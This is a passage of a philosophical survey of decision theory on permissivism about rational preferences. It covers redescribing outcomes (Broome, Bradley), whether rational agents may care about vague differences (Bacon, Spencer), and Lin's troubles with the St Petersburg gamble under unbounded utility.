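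Now suppose that next year the agents' chances of offering Rome are 60% and 40%. If Maurice's values haven't changed, he should again choose the agent more likely to offer Rome, whose expected utility is 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the other. If he picks the other agent, no utilities for the two outcomes can explain both years' choices, because the first choice requires him to prefer H/R to mountaineering and the second requires the opposite. So expected utility theory does seem to forbid a pattern of practical choices.

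But Maurice can use the same trick again and say that staying at home after rejecting an agent with a 20% chance of offering Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after rejecting one with a 40% chance. If outcomes include every gamble that a person rejected, we can always assign a utility of 1 to everything that might result from the options she picks and 0 to everything that might have resulted from the others, so she will maximise expected utility whatever she does.

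Schwarz accepts this conclusion in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way, and who would be pursuing that goal very well. Schwarz doesn't think this is a defect, because philosophers use expected utility theory to study how people should pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they need to assume much more about what people want.

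This suggests that risk helps the moderate Humean only if we know something about the agent's concerns. If Maurice cares about cowardice but not about the percentages he rejected, his choice of travel agents in the second year is a mistake, but it isn't one if he cares about both.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Mamou's own reply to Broome is about how decision problems are described. When a textbook example has someone bet on the colour of a ball, and describes the outcomes as sums of money, we assume that she doesn't care about the colour for its own sake. According to Mamou, decision theorists always assume that the description contains everything the agent finds relevant.

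If Maurice says that home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, his preferences are irrational. If he instead says that he needs the four outcomes in the table, they are rational, but he can't say both. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is correct, and Mamou thinks that moderate Humeanism doesn't either, because it is about preferences between outcomes we have already described. So a moderate Humean can accept limits on redescription, and step 6 of Broome's argument is false.

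Mamou applies the same idea to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. But when the experimenters describe the same programmes in terms of deaths, most subjects prefer the gamble to the programme in which 400 people will die. Their answers are inconsistent only if they care about nothing except how many people live and die.

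Jeffrey's rule, which averages the values of the ways a proposition could be true, removes the cycle only while Maurice doesn't know which alternative he will get. Suppose he thinks that if he stays at home, he is equally likely to have turned down Rome or the mountains. Staying at home is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 to him, which puts it between Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1. When he learns what the alternative is, the value of staying at home changes to 3 or 0, and he makes the same cyclic choices as before. Mamou therefore concludes that we still have to ask which features of the options Maurice should include.

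Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at this earlier stage, when someone is deciding how to describe her options. The stage makes little difference to the debate about permissivism. Worlds already include every difference between Maurice's options, and his utility function shows which of those differences he cares about. It gives H/R and H/M the same number if the three-outcome description is complete, and different numbers if the four-outcome description is right. Permissivists and their critics disagree about which of these functions a rational person could have, and we can't settle that disagreement by saying that decision theorists don't discuss it.

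### Bradley's defence of moderate Humeanism

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) grants Broome that consistency can't constrain anyone who isn't indifferent to some differences. But he points out that this indifference can come from the agent's own values, such as a commitment to impartiality, and need not be required by rationality. If someone with this commitment can give a medicine to one of two equally sick patients, she will be indifferent about which of them gets it, and transitivity then limits how she can compare either choice with a third.

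For example, Filipović tells us that Herb's only objective is a high return. Fiat shares earn the same whether he turned down Renault or Volkswagen, so by his own standards "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are equally good. His cycle is therefore irrational, even without a rule against caring about rejected shares. If he also ultimately cares about his feelings about rejected shares, then a high return isn't his only objective.

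Broome could answer that, on Bradley's view, a person may have any values she likes, so any pattern of practical preferences could be rational for somebody. This is true, but it doesn't mean that any pattern could be rational for any given person. Given Herb's values, there are choices he can't rationally make. Moderate Humeans can say this, unlike extreme Humeans. The two also disagree about someone who prefers H/R to R/H, R/H to M/R, and M/R to H/R, where the outcomes already include everything she cares about.

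I think the most that Broome's argument establishes against Bradley is that we can't tell from a person's choices alone that she is irrational.

 The inference from Humeanism to extreme Humeanism needs more than that.

### Telling outcomes apart

Broome's other remedy, which Filipović reports from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Herb's two ways of buying Fiat would then be a single outcome, and he couldn't escape his cycle by dividing it.

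This rule makes weak permissivism true by definition. If two outcomes are different under the rule, it can be rational to prefer one to the other, so some rational agent values them differently. A counterexample would need two different outcomes that every rational agent must value equally, but under the rule those count as one outcome.

Broome says that the rule and the requirement of indifference amount to the same thing. For the purpose of criticising Herb they do, since we forbid the same choices whether we say that he has invented a distinction between outcomes or that he has an irrational preference between them. But weak permissivism is true on one formulation and false on the other. The claim is worth arguing about only if we can tell worlds apart without first asking what it is rational to prefer.

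Schwarz gives another reason not to count outcomes in Broome's way. He imagines someone who prefers *x* to *y* although rationality requires indifference. She chooses *x* when she can, and would pay to get it. If *x* and *y* are one outcome, her utility function can't represent this preference, and we have to say that she violates expected utility theory when she pays. Schwarz thinks this is a poor description of her, because she is doing exactly what she should given what she wants. If anything is wrong, it is her desire. To say so, we need a utility function that can give *x* and *y* different numbers.

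The rule is also hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that cowardice plays no part. If Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a chance to climb some. Whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes the outcome worse, and Filipović argues that we can't decide this without deciding whether Maurice may rationally distinguish between the outcomes. If feeling silly is a justifier, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of certain purchases isn't one too.

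Schwarz suggests treating outcomes as complete worlds, which always include whatever the agent cares about, even if her goals are unreasonable. This also gives weak permissivism some content, as long as we have an independent account of when two worlds differ.

### Exchanging two people

Worlds that differ only in who is who are a difficult case for any such account. Ada and Bea are twins who are exactly alike, even in their memories. In one world, Ada sleeps in a warm room and Bea in a cold one. In the other, they have swapped places completely, so Bea has the warm room and everything else that was Ada's, including her friends and her past, and Ada has everything that was Bea's. Without names, we would describe both worlds the same way, as containing two exactly similar people, one warm and one cold.

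Philosophers disagree about whether these are two distinct worlds. Suppose they are. Someone who cares only about how many people are warm will be indifferent between them. But weak permissivism requires only one rational agent who isn't indifferent, and Ada is an obvious candidate because she would rather be warm. Bea has the opposite preference, so two-way preference holds here as well.

Other people could also care. Ada's father might want her to have the warm room because she is Ada, not because of anything that distinguishes her from Bea. Parents don't usually think that an exactly similar child in their own child's place would be just as good, even if they know they would have loved that child instead. It would be surprising if this were irrational.

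Now suppose that there is only one world, because worlds can't differ merely in who is who. This doesn't threaten weak permissivism, which is a claim about pairs of different worlds, but we then need another explanation of Ada's preference. Perhaps she cares about which place in the world is hers, an explanation that follows David Lewis's account of attitudes about oneself. Even if she knew everything about the world except which room she was in, she could still hope that it was the warm one. A utility function that assigns numbers only to worlds can't represent this hope. We would have to assign numbers to pairs of a world and a person in it, and weak permissivists would have to say whether their claim extends to those pairs.

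The weak claim would be threatened if this case involved two worlds and rational people could care only about their own place and about facts that we can state without names. Ada's preference would then be a preference between places, her father's would be irrational, and everyone would have to value the two worlds equally. A critic who says this has to explain what is wrong with the father's attachment.

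It is harder to find someone who cares whether two electrons are exchanged. Perhaps someone could be fond of a particular electron, but a weak permissivist may not need to appeal to such a person. In quantum mechanics, exchanging two electrons doesn't produce a new physical state, which is a reason, independent of preference, to think that there is only one world here. If the weak permissivist said instead that there is only one world because nobody could rationally care which electron is which, she would be using Broome's rule again.

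## Caring about vague differences

Suppose Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs and we know the length, thickness and position of each. We may still be unsure whether Harry is bald, and more measurements wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a two-headed man who loses one of his heads. No inquiry could settle whether this counts as decapitation.

Bacon treats Harry's being bald and his not being bald as two different possibilities here, and thinks that rational people must value them equally. Spencer thinks it is sometimes rational to prefer one such possibility to the other.

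### Indices

Spencer calls the most specific possibilities "indices". An index settles every question, including vague ones, so indices are worlds in the sense used so far. A precise index is a set of all the indices that agree on every exact matter. Two indices are co-precise if they belong to the same precise index. Two propositions are co-precise if each is consistent and entails the exact facts of the same precise index. A proposition is vague if it is true at one index and false at another that is co-precise with it, and otherwise it is precise.

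Both philosophers assume that every proposition is either true or false, so there is a largest number of hairs that Harry could have and still be bald. Epistemicism makes the same assumption. Watson (2026) describes epistemicism as the view that a bald person and a non-bald person can differ by a single hair, although we cannot know the truth in such cases.

The orthodox view is that all propositions are precise, so each precise index contains just one index. The arguments against it are about belief. Someone who knows every exact fact about Harry's hair might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that he is bald. If that proposition were precise, the exact facts would either entail it or rule it out, and probability theory would require her credence to be 1 or 0.

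Learning provides another argument. Suppose you think Harry is equally likely to have one hair or 30,000, and a reliable friend tells you that he is bald. If your credence that he is bald given 30,000 hairs was 1/2, your credence that he has one hair should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. No precise proposition could have this effect, because each would either rule out at least one of the two numbers or leave them equally likely.

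An opponent could deny that what you learn, or are uncertain about, is a proposition. Spencer doesn't take sides and asks only what it would be rational to care about if there were vague propositions. But unlike Broome's rule for dividing outcomes, these arguments give us a reason to distinguish co-precise worlds that has nothing to do with preference.

Bacon and Spencer assume that the exact facts necessitate the vague ones. If Harry is bald with 30,000 hairs, he couldn't have had exactly the same hair without being bald. So only one of the two co-precise possibilities could really have been the case, and we just can't rule out the other. A weak permissivist could avoid the problem by limiting the claim to worlds that could really have been the case, but a utility function limited in this way would misrepresent people's concerns, because people also care about possibilities they can't rule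 out.

### Bacon's rule

In terms of utility functions, Bacon's position has three parts:

- **Vagueness.** Some distinct indices are co-precise.
- **Indifference.** A utility function is irrational if it gives any two co-precise indices different values.
- **Richness.** A utility function is rational if it gives all co-precise indices the same value.

Suppose Harry could have 1, 30,000 or 100,000 hairs, and that only the middle number leaves it unclear whether he is bald. If we ignore all other vague matters, there are four indices:

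| | 1 hair | 30,000 hairs, bald | 30,000 hairs, not bald | 100,000 hairs | Rational for Bacon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants Harry to have 100,000 hairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Dreads his having exactly 30,000 | 7 | −50 | −50 | 3 | Yes |
| Wants him not to be bald | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

Bacon accepts strong permissivism about exact facts, since we can put any numbers we like in the table as long as the two middle columns match. But he denies weak permissivism about indices, because the middle columns represent different indices that everyone has to value equally.

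The rule applies only to intrinsic concern. In Spencer's example, someone finds a fossil in the back yard and may well care whether it is very old. But Bacon thinks she should stop caring once she learns its exact age, even if she is still unsure whether that age counts as "very old".

On Bacon's view, the weak claim is false, but the rational utility functions meet every condition needed to derive the strong claim from it. They include the constants, and adding, rescaling or multiplying them produces functions that also ignore vague differences. In the example of the three heights, by contrast, the weak claim was true, but the strong claim was false because the product of rational utility functions wasn't always rational.

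With finitely many worlds, anyone who accepts those conditions but denies weak permissivism must hold a view of this form. We can put two worlds in the same group whenever no rational utility function distinguishes them. The earlier proof, applied to groups instead of worlds, then shows that every utility function that ignores differences within groups is rational. On Bacon's view, these groups are the precise indices.

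This grouping also lets Bacon explain what precision is. Defining a precise proposition as a set of precise indices is circular unless we can say what makes an index precise. Bacon can answer that precise indices are the groups we get by distinguishing worlds only when some rational person could care about the difference. For this he doesn't need Richness. He needs only that rational people must ignore all differences within a precise index, and that for any two precise indices some rational person values them differently. The definition therefore needs weak permissivism about exact facts, but not strong permissivism.

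### Pain

An obvious objection to Bacon is that people rationally care about pain for its own sake, even though some sensations are borderline cases of pain. The same objection applies to love, friendship, knowledge and beauty, which are also vague. Bacon accepts that we shouldn't care about happiness for its own sake. He thinks we achieve happiness by pursuing more specific things, and that we should care about those instead.

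Spencer doesn't think the objection succeeds. Suppose painfulness comes in exact degrees, and the worst sensation Rosa has today is painful to degree 12. To count as a pain, a sensation might need to exceed degree 10, or it might need to exceed degree 15. If Rosa wants there to be no pain, in addition to wanting her sensations to be less painful, she must hope the threshold is 15. But the higher threshold wouldn't make her feel any better. Spencer calls it "bizarre to have any preference about where the threshold for pain lies."

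It seems obvious only that it's rational to care how painful things are. If no propositions are vague, the proposition that there is pain is just the proposition that something exceeds a particular degree of painfulness, and it's rational to care about that. If some propositions are vague, we can explain the ordinary concern with pain as a concern with how painful things are.

A bizarre concern may still be rational, as Spencer's bouletic permissivist would insist. Bacon allows the bizarre concern with whether a glass is at least 65.7% full, but forbids people to care whether it is at least pretty full. Spencer finds this contrast hard to believe, especially if a glass is necessarily pretty full exactly when it is at least 65.7% full.

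Bacon could try to explain the contrast the way Spencer explains what is odd about Rosa. Someone who wants the glass to be at least 65.7% full cares only about the water, whereas someone who wants it to be pretty full also cares where "pretty full" begins. The two desires do differ in this way, but Bacon would still need to say why only one of them is irrational.

### Vague words and graded concerns

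Chappell (2016), in *Do we have Vague Projects?*, argues that people rarely have vague concerns. We use vague words as shorthand for graded concerns. An author who says she wants to write a good book usually wants it to be as good as possible and to take as little time as possible, and she trades these off rather than aiming for a particular level of quality. Even a cynic who wants the book to be only just good enough may really want a promotion. Similarly, someone who doesn't want to be bald probably wants other people not to think badly of his appearance.

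Chappell doubts that any sane person has a basic desire not to fall under the English word "bald". But such a desire would be about language, and Bacon's vague propositions aren't. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, points out that we could change the status of the sentence "Harry is bald" by changing what its words mean, but to change whether Harry is bald, we would have to do something to his head.

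In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson accepts that some projects have vague goals. He is replying to Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who think such projects show that rational people shouldn't always maximise utility. One of his examples is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, so it seems he can always put off starting.

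If a cairn needs exactly 15 stones, the shepherd's problem is easy to solve. He has ten hours until nightfall, and each stone takes half an hour and loses him 4 units of utility in missed television. The cairn is worth 200 units. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start work, for a total utility of 200 − 15 × 4 = 140.

Vagueness about the number needn't change the method. Suppose the shepherd thinks the minimum for a cairn is equally likely to be 13, 14, 15, 16 or 17 stones. From the 13th stone to the 17th, each one raises the probability of a cairn by 0.2, which is worth 40 units and costs only 4. So he should lay 17 stones, for a total of 200 − 17 × 4 = 132, and start an hour earlier. Someone who wants a cairn for its own sake can therefore follow expected utility theory perfectly well, and if Bacon thinks this desire is irrational he needs another reason. (Chappell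 replies that a shepherd who wants a guide cares whether he will notice the stones, not whether they are a cairn.)

Even people with graded concerns can have vague values. In a puzzle by Warren Quinn, someone wears a device that gives her $10,000 each time she turns up a dial, but permanently increases her pain by a small amount. Elson models the money as adding 5 units of value per setting and the pain as subtracting about 1.333^*k* units at setting *k*. On this model she should stop at setting 10, where the total is about 32.3, compared with 31.7 at setting 9 and 31.4 at setting 11. A real person's feelings about money and pain are less exact, so it may be vague where she should stop. The two things she cares about are still precise. It is vague which utility function she has, but all the candidates may satisfy Bacon's rule.

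Chappell allows one possible exception, a child on her first flight who longs to be inside a cloud. It may be vague whether the plane is ever fully inside one. Suppose the pilot shows her the exact density of the droplets all around the plane, and she still hopes that she was inside a cloud. Chappell is asking only whether people have vague concerns, but if this child's hope is rational, Bacon's indifference principle is false. Anyone who accepts the wish for parsley on the moon as rational should find it hard to call hers irrational.

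### Survival, kosher food and Darryl's daughter

People seem to care about some vague matters more seriously. Williams describes a man called Alpha who cares only about what will happen to himself. He is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is Alpha. Beforehand, he can give up about $100, which he would otherwise spend on parties, so that Omega will receive thousands. His utilities are:

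| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Don't invest | 10 | −90 |

If this is a case of vagueness in Bacon's sense, and the columns differ in nothing exact, then Bacon has to say that each row should contain the same number twice. That means Alpha shouldn't care whether he survives once he knows exactly what the machine will do. This is hard to accept if identity is what matters in survival, but Parfit denied that it is. If Alpha should care only about how much of his psychology continues, survival is like pain and the example doesn't count against Bacon's view.

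One of Spencer's examples is tref, food that isn't kosher. Suppose an observant Jew learns every exact fact about a stew she has eaten and how the cook made it, but the stew is a borderline case of tref. It isn't bizarre for her to hope it was kosher. Bacon has to say that she can't be fully rational unless she stops caring in such cases, which means no fully rational person can be fully committed to keeping kosher. He might reply that she actually cares about what a rabbi would say about the stew, which could be an exact fact. But she may want to have kept the law, not just to have got a favourable ruling.

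Spencer's main moral example comes from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and somewhere in between it is unclear whether he has done wrong. Suppose he looks away for 31 seconds. Spencer argues as follows:

1. The exact facts leave open whether looking away for 31 seconds was permissible.
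2. If so, it is rational for Darryl to prefer that it was permissible, even given all the exact facts.
3. So Bacon's indifference principle is false.

Bacon could deny the first premise only by claiming that permissibility is never vague, which Spencer finds incredible. Spencer adds that we can create vague cases of permissibility by giving consent. If a woman consents to being touched only by bald people, and Harry touches her, whether he wronged her depends on whether he is bald.

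The second premise is weaker. Spencer supports it by saying that we would worry about Darryl's decency if he didn't care whether he had acted wrongly. A defender of Bacon might say that a decent father cares about his daughter's safety and his own negligence, and that Darryl already knows exactly how much danger she was in and how negligent he was. If he still hopes the permissible limit is longer than 31 seconds, he seems to care where a threshold lies, as Rosa does.

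But Spencer also describes the question as whether Darryl mistreated his daughter, and it would be strange to tell Darryl that this doesn't matter because he knows the exact length of the lapse. The premise is also only that Darryl may care, while Bacon has to claim that no rational person may. Bacon would have to hold that rationality sometimes requires indifference to right and wrong, which some philosophers think it forbids.

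### One more person

Spencer's argument about comparative goodness concerns adding one person to a population. One world contains 99 happy people. Each of a million others contains 99 people just like them and one more, who is very happy in the first of these worlds, slightly less happy in the next, and so on down to misery in the last. Adding the very happy person makes things better, and adding the miserable one makes them worse. For someone in between, it seems unclear whether the world with her or the world without her is better, even if we know exactly what her life would be like.

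Suppose one of the 99 must decide whether to create this person. It seems rational to prefer creating her on the supposition that this is better, and not creating her on the supposition that that is better. For example, someone might have these utilities:

| | Creating her is better | Not creating her is better |
|---|---|---|
| Create her | 1 | 0 |
| Don't create her | 0 | 1 |

The two possibilities in each row are co-precise, so under Bacon's rule, creating her must have utility *a* in both columns, and not creating her must have utility *b* in both. The preference on the left requires *a* > *b* and the one on the right requires *b* > *a*, so nobody can rationally have both preferences.

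It doesn't help Bacon to say that it is vague whether creating her is better, but never vague whether not creating her is better. Someone who cares about goodness might then prefer creating her if that is better and be indifferent if it isn't. This would require both *a* > *b* and *a* = *b*.

The argument has two premises that Bacon might deny. The first is that it's sometimes vague whether one world is better than another, even when the exact facts about both are settled. This seems likely, because we can't say where in the series the worlds stop being better, just as we can't say where baldness begins. The second, weaker premise is that it's rational to prefer whichever world is better in this way. Spencer mentions that Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson defend views on which people shouldn't always defer to what is morally better when they are unsure what that is.

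Bacon could suggest that the person deciding should instead follow some precise standard, such as creating anyone whose happiness exceeds degree 40. Since the precise facts necessitate the vague ones, some precise standard always agrees with what is better. But she doesn't know which one. She would be choosing a degree and caring about it, when she wanted to know which world is better.

### Truth

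Suppose many people guess the largest number of hairs that Harry could have and still be bald, and between them they guess every number that might be right. Exactly one of them is right, though nobody will ever find out who. Each might reasonably hope to be right.

Spencer's argument from truth has the same form as the one about Darryl. Suppose Karl believes that Harry is bald. The exact facts include his belief but not whether it is true, so there are two co-precise worlds, one in which he is right and one in which he is wrong. If it is rational for him to prefer being right, Bacon's principle is false. Bacon's own theory implies that there are such worlds, so he has to say that Karl's preference is irrational.

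Spencer thinks it is obviously rational to care about getting things right, even though it can be vague whether someone has, because getting things right is the aim of inquiry. Similarly, a race walker may aim to walk a distance faster than ever before, although it can be vague whether she briefly had both feet off the ground and so wasn't walking. Spencer is less sure that people should care whether a state on the border between believing and imagining counts as a belief. As with pain, the exact facts about the state may be all that matters.

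To treat truth like pain, Bacon would need a precise substitute for it. One candidate is the strength of the evidence. But people care about evidence largely because they want the truth, so it would be odd to require them to care about evidence instead.

Another candidate is "precise truth", which a proposition has only if it is true at every co-precise index. If Harry is borderline bald, neither "Harry is bald" nor "Harry isn't bald" is precisely true. Spencer objects that rational people don't treat all unsettled propositions alike. If Harry has slightly fewer hairs than his friend Harrier and both are borderline cases, it is reasonable to be more confident that Harry is bald than that Harrier is. The extra confidence makes sense if we are trying to believe what is true, but it is hard to see what purpose it serves if only precise truth matters.

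This is a strong argument, but it assumes that truth is still worth wanting when nothing exact depends on it. Someone could object that the guessing game is pointless and that the players only think they care about winning. But plenty of games are pointless, and it isn't usually irrational to want to win them.

### A conflict with probability theory?

Spencer also gives an argument that doesn't involve wanting one's own beliefs to be true. Philosophers sometimes use an epistemic utility function to score credences by how close they are to the truth. On one common measure, a credence of 0.6 that Harry is bald scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if he is bald and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if he isn't. So the same credence can score differently at two co-precise worlds. A credence function is ideal at a world if no other scores higher there.

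The argument has four premises:

1. If no rational utility function distinguishes co-precise worlds, no rational epistemic utility function does either.
2. There are two co-precise worlds such that some rational credence function can suppose each of them to be actual (the same one or different ones).
3. The ideal credence functions at a world are the ones that rational people would have on supposing that this world is actual.
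4. Rational credences obey probability theory.

Let Harry have 30,000 hairs in both worlds but be bald only in the first. On supposing the first world, a rational person is certain that Harry is bald, so by premise 3 this certainty is part of an ideal credence function there. If Bacon is right about utility, premise 1 implies that the same function is ideal at the second world. By premise 3 again, some rational person would have this function on supposing the second world, and so would be certain that Harry is bald even though he isn't bald there. Premise 4 rules this out, because it requires that person's credence that Harry is bald to be 0.

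Bacon accepts premise 4 and would find it difficult to give up. Spencer describes an alternative, inspired by the philosopher Hartry Field, on which someone who knows that Harry is a borderline case should have a credence of 0 that he is bald and a credence of 0 that he isn't. This fits well with indifference to vague differences, but it breaks the rule that the two credences must add up to 1. It would also undermine the argument that began with someone who had a credence of 0.5 that Harry is bald.

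Premise 1 is the weakest. Spencer defends it by saying that if someone's credences score higher in one world than in another, it is rational to prefer the first world, other things being equal. But a score can measure how accurate a credence is without being something anyone should want for its own sake. A good chess move is good by the standards of chess, whether or not a rational person could care about chess. Someone who isn't convinced that Karl may care about being right will probably reject premise 1 for the same reason, so the argument from probability adds less than it first seems to.

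### Exact concerns and the remaining pairs

Spencer also doubts Bacon's richness principle. Spencer suspects that if any utility functions are irrational, so are some of those that ignore all vague differences. The examples make this plausible. Whatever is wrong with wanting a glass to be pretty full seems equally wrong with wanting it to be at least 65.7% full, and Jonas's critics would say the same about his exact height.

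Giving up richness would do limited damage to Bacon's theory, since his definition of precision needs only the weak claim about exact facts. Giving up indifference would be worse, because the definition would then draw distinctions inside precise indices. Spencer concludes that we would no longer have a clear account of what vague propositions are, which is a reason to doubt that there are any. If there are none, co-precise worlds are never distinct, and this threat to weak permissivism disappears.

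If some co-precise worlds differ neither in what is kosher nor in what is better, Spencer's arguments don't establish weak permissivism. One pair of co-precise worlds that a rational person could value differently is enough to refute Bacon, but weak permissivism requires such a person for every pair. Someone can value two worlds differently out of concern for what is kosher only if the worlds differ in what is kosher, and out of concern for goodness only if they differ in what is better.

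Caring about truth can distinguish more indices, because any two differ over the truth of some proposition. Spencer infers in a draft of the paper that rational utility is as fine-grained as rational credence. But someone who wants beliefs to be true can distinguish two co-precise worlds only if somebody in them has a belief about the matter on which they differ. Suppose two worlds contain only rocks and differ only in whether one pile of stones is a heap. Nobody in them is right or wrong about the pile, or wrongs anyone by moving it. Someone who valued these worlds differently would have to care about the heap for its own sake, like the child who wants to be inside a cloud, or want reality to match an opinion that nobody there holds.

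## The St Petersburg gamble and unbounded value

If strong permissivism is true, a rational agent could have a utility function with no upper limit. However good an outcome was for her, some other outcome would be twice as good. Her desires needn't be strange, since she might just want to live as long as possible and value every happy year equally, or want as many people as possible to be happy and value every person equally. But agents like her have trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713.

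### The gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the prize has a utility of 2^*n*.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2^*n* |
| Utility of the prize | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2^*n* |
| Probability × utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected utility is the sum of the last row, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which eventually exceeds any number we choose. So the gamble has no finite expected utility, although every prize is finite.

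In the original version the prizes were sums of money, and we can avoid the problem if we suppose that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If $2ⁿ has a utility of *n*, the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as $4 for certain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out, this doesn't help if the prizes are in utility. We can offer the same person $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, which have utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. For any utility function without an upper limit, we can find a series of prizes that at least double in utility each time.

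With finitely many worlds, every utility function has a highest value, so the problem arises only if there are infinitely many worlds, a case the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't cover.

### Lin's bid

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, an agent who values each additional dollar equally. She also respects dominance, so she prefers one option to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. Lin sees a ticket on eBay for the St Petersburg gamble, which has prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on, and wonders how much to bid.

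Suppose the ticket paid nothing unless heads came up within the first *n* tosses. It would then be worth exactly $*n* to Lin. The real ticket always pays at least as much and might pay more, so it is worth more than $*n*. This is true for every *n*, so the ticket is worth more to her than any sum of money.

She might try bidding something that she values more than any sum of money, such as true love. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so she would be certain to end up worse off. A bet that pays $1 if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to her, and although no coin has that value, we can imagine one that does. But we can't imagine an outcome that is worth exactly as much as the St Petersburg ticket, because any outcome is either no better than some sum of money, and so worse than the ticket, or better than every sum, and so better than the ticket.

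Using more exotic numbers doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, and gives the gamble an expected value of roughly log₂ *ω*, where *ω* is infinite. One advantage is that a 50% chance of getting a ticket is worth half as much as a ticket, whereas half of ∞ is still ∞. But an outcome worth log₂ *ω* would be better than any prize the ticket could pay. Lin would therefore prefer that outcome to the ticket, even though the theory gives them the same value.

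Russell and Isaacs put little weight on the intuition that it is foolish to give a million dollars for a ticket that pays $8 or less seven times out of eight, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000. Russell and Isaacs also don't think that the lack of a fair price is enough to make Lin irrational. Their main objection is about what happens after she has won the auction.

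### A wasted journey

Lin now has a ticket, A. Someone in Long Beach has a ticket, B, for a separate gamble with the same prizes, and offers to swap B for A and add $100. The return taxi fare is $50. Lin's possible plans lead to these results:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go and swap | B + $50 |
| Go and keep A | A − $50 |

The tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes, so she sets off, intending to swap. On the doorstep she learns that B has paid out $16. Swapping would now give her $116, but A is still worth more to her than any sum of money, so she goes home with A. She would have done this whatever B had paid out, since any prize is finite. By following her preferences at each stage, she is certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

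If Lin could predict her change of mind, she would stay at home. But in another version of the story, from Russell and Isaacs, foresight doesn't help. The owner of B will visit Lin, tell her what A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin can pay $50 to prevent the visit. She knows that once she hears what A has paid, she will make the swap, whatever the figure. For now, B − $100 seems worse to her than A − $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the information. She could have had the visit, declined the swap and kept both A and her $50.

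The man who ignores future Tuesdays also paid fees that left him worse off, but his values changed when Tuesday came. Lin's utility function stays the same and only her information changes, so we can't excuse her by saying that each of her utility functions was fine while she had it.

### The Countable Sure-Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs diagnose Lin's problem as a violation of a principle about conditional preferences:

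**Countable Sure-Thing Principle.** This principle applies to any finite or countably infinite list of events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which will happen. An agent who finds B at least as good as A on the supposition of each event must find B at least as good as A overall. If the agent also prefers B on the supposition of at least one event, the agent must prefer B overall.

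(An infinite list is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Suppose we divide the possibilities by how many tosses A takes. Given any particular number, A pays a known sum, so Lin prefers B. By the principle, she must prefer B overall. But if we divide the possibilities by how many tosses B takes, the same reasoning implies that she must prefer A overall, and she can't prefer each gamble to the other.

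If we allow only finite lists, we get a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which is central to standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting the finite principle support the countable one just as well. People who violate either principle can end up with a plan that is certain to be worse than another they could have followed. They will also sometimes pay to avoid free information, and may know in advance that they will regret a choice. Another argument comes from Frank Arntzenius. Suppose a friend with the same values and initial beliefs as Lin has found out what B paid, but may tell her only what to do. It seems Lin should take the advice. She knows the friend will tell her to keep A whatever B paid, yet beforehand she would rather commit herself to swapping.

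These arguments apply whether the question she learns the answer to has finitely or infinitely many possible answers. Many ordinary questions may have infinitely many, such as exactly how things will look when we open the curtains.

Some philosophers reply that rationality imposes no joint standard on choices made at different times. On this "time-slice" view, Lin before the journey and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who may each choose rationally even though together they do badly. Russell and Isaacs answer that this view would undermine the argument for the finite principle in the same way. They also think the argument doesn't need a standard for choices over time, because we can ask which plan Lin endorses now.

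Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that in infinite cases, rational people needn't avoid dominated options. When there are infinitely many plans, every plan may be worse than some other, so we can hardly blame someone for choosing one of them. Nils was in this position when he could choose any height and wanted to be as tall as possible without reaching 180 cm. But Lin has only three plans, and staying at home isn't certain to be worse than either of the others.

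The comparison with the finite principle won't persuade everyone. People with the preferences in Allais's example already reject the finite principle. Russell and Isaacs also concede that some arguments for it, such as those about the long run, don't extend so easily to infinite lists. Someone who relied only on those arguments could accept the finite principle without accepting its infinite counterpart.

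If the countable principle is a requirement of rationality, it causes an unexpected problem for moderate Humeans, who don't want to restrict anyone's ends. The principle only constrains how preferences fit together, but it rules out valuing every happy year equally, however many there are, at least for people who might face such gambles.

### The same ranking on a bounded scale

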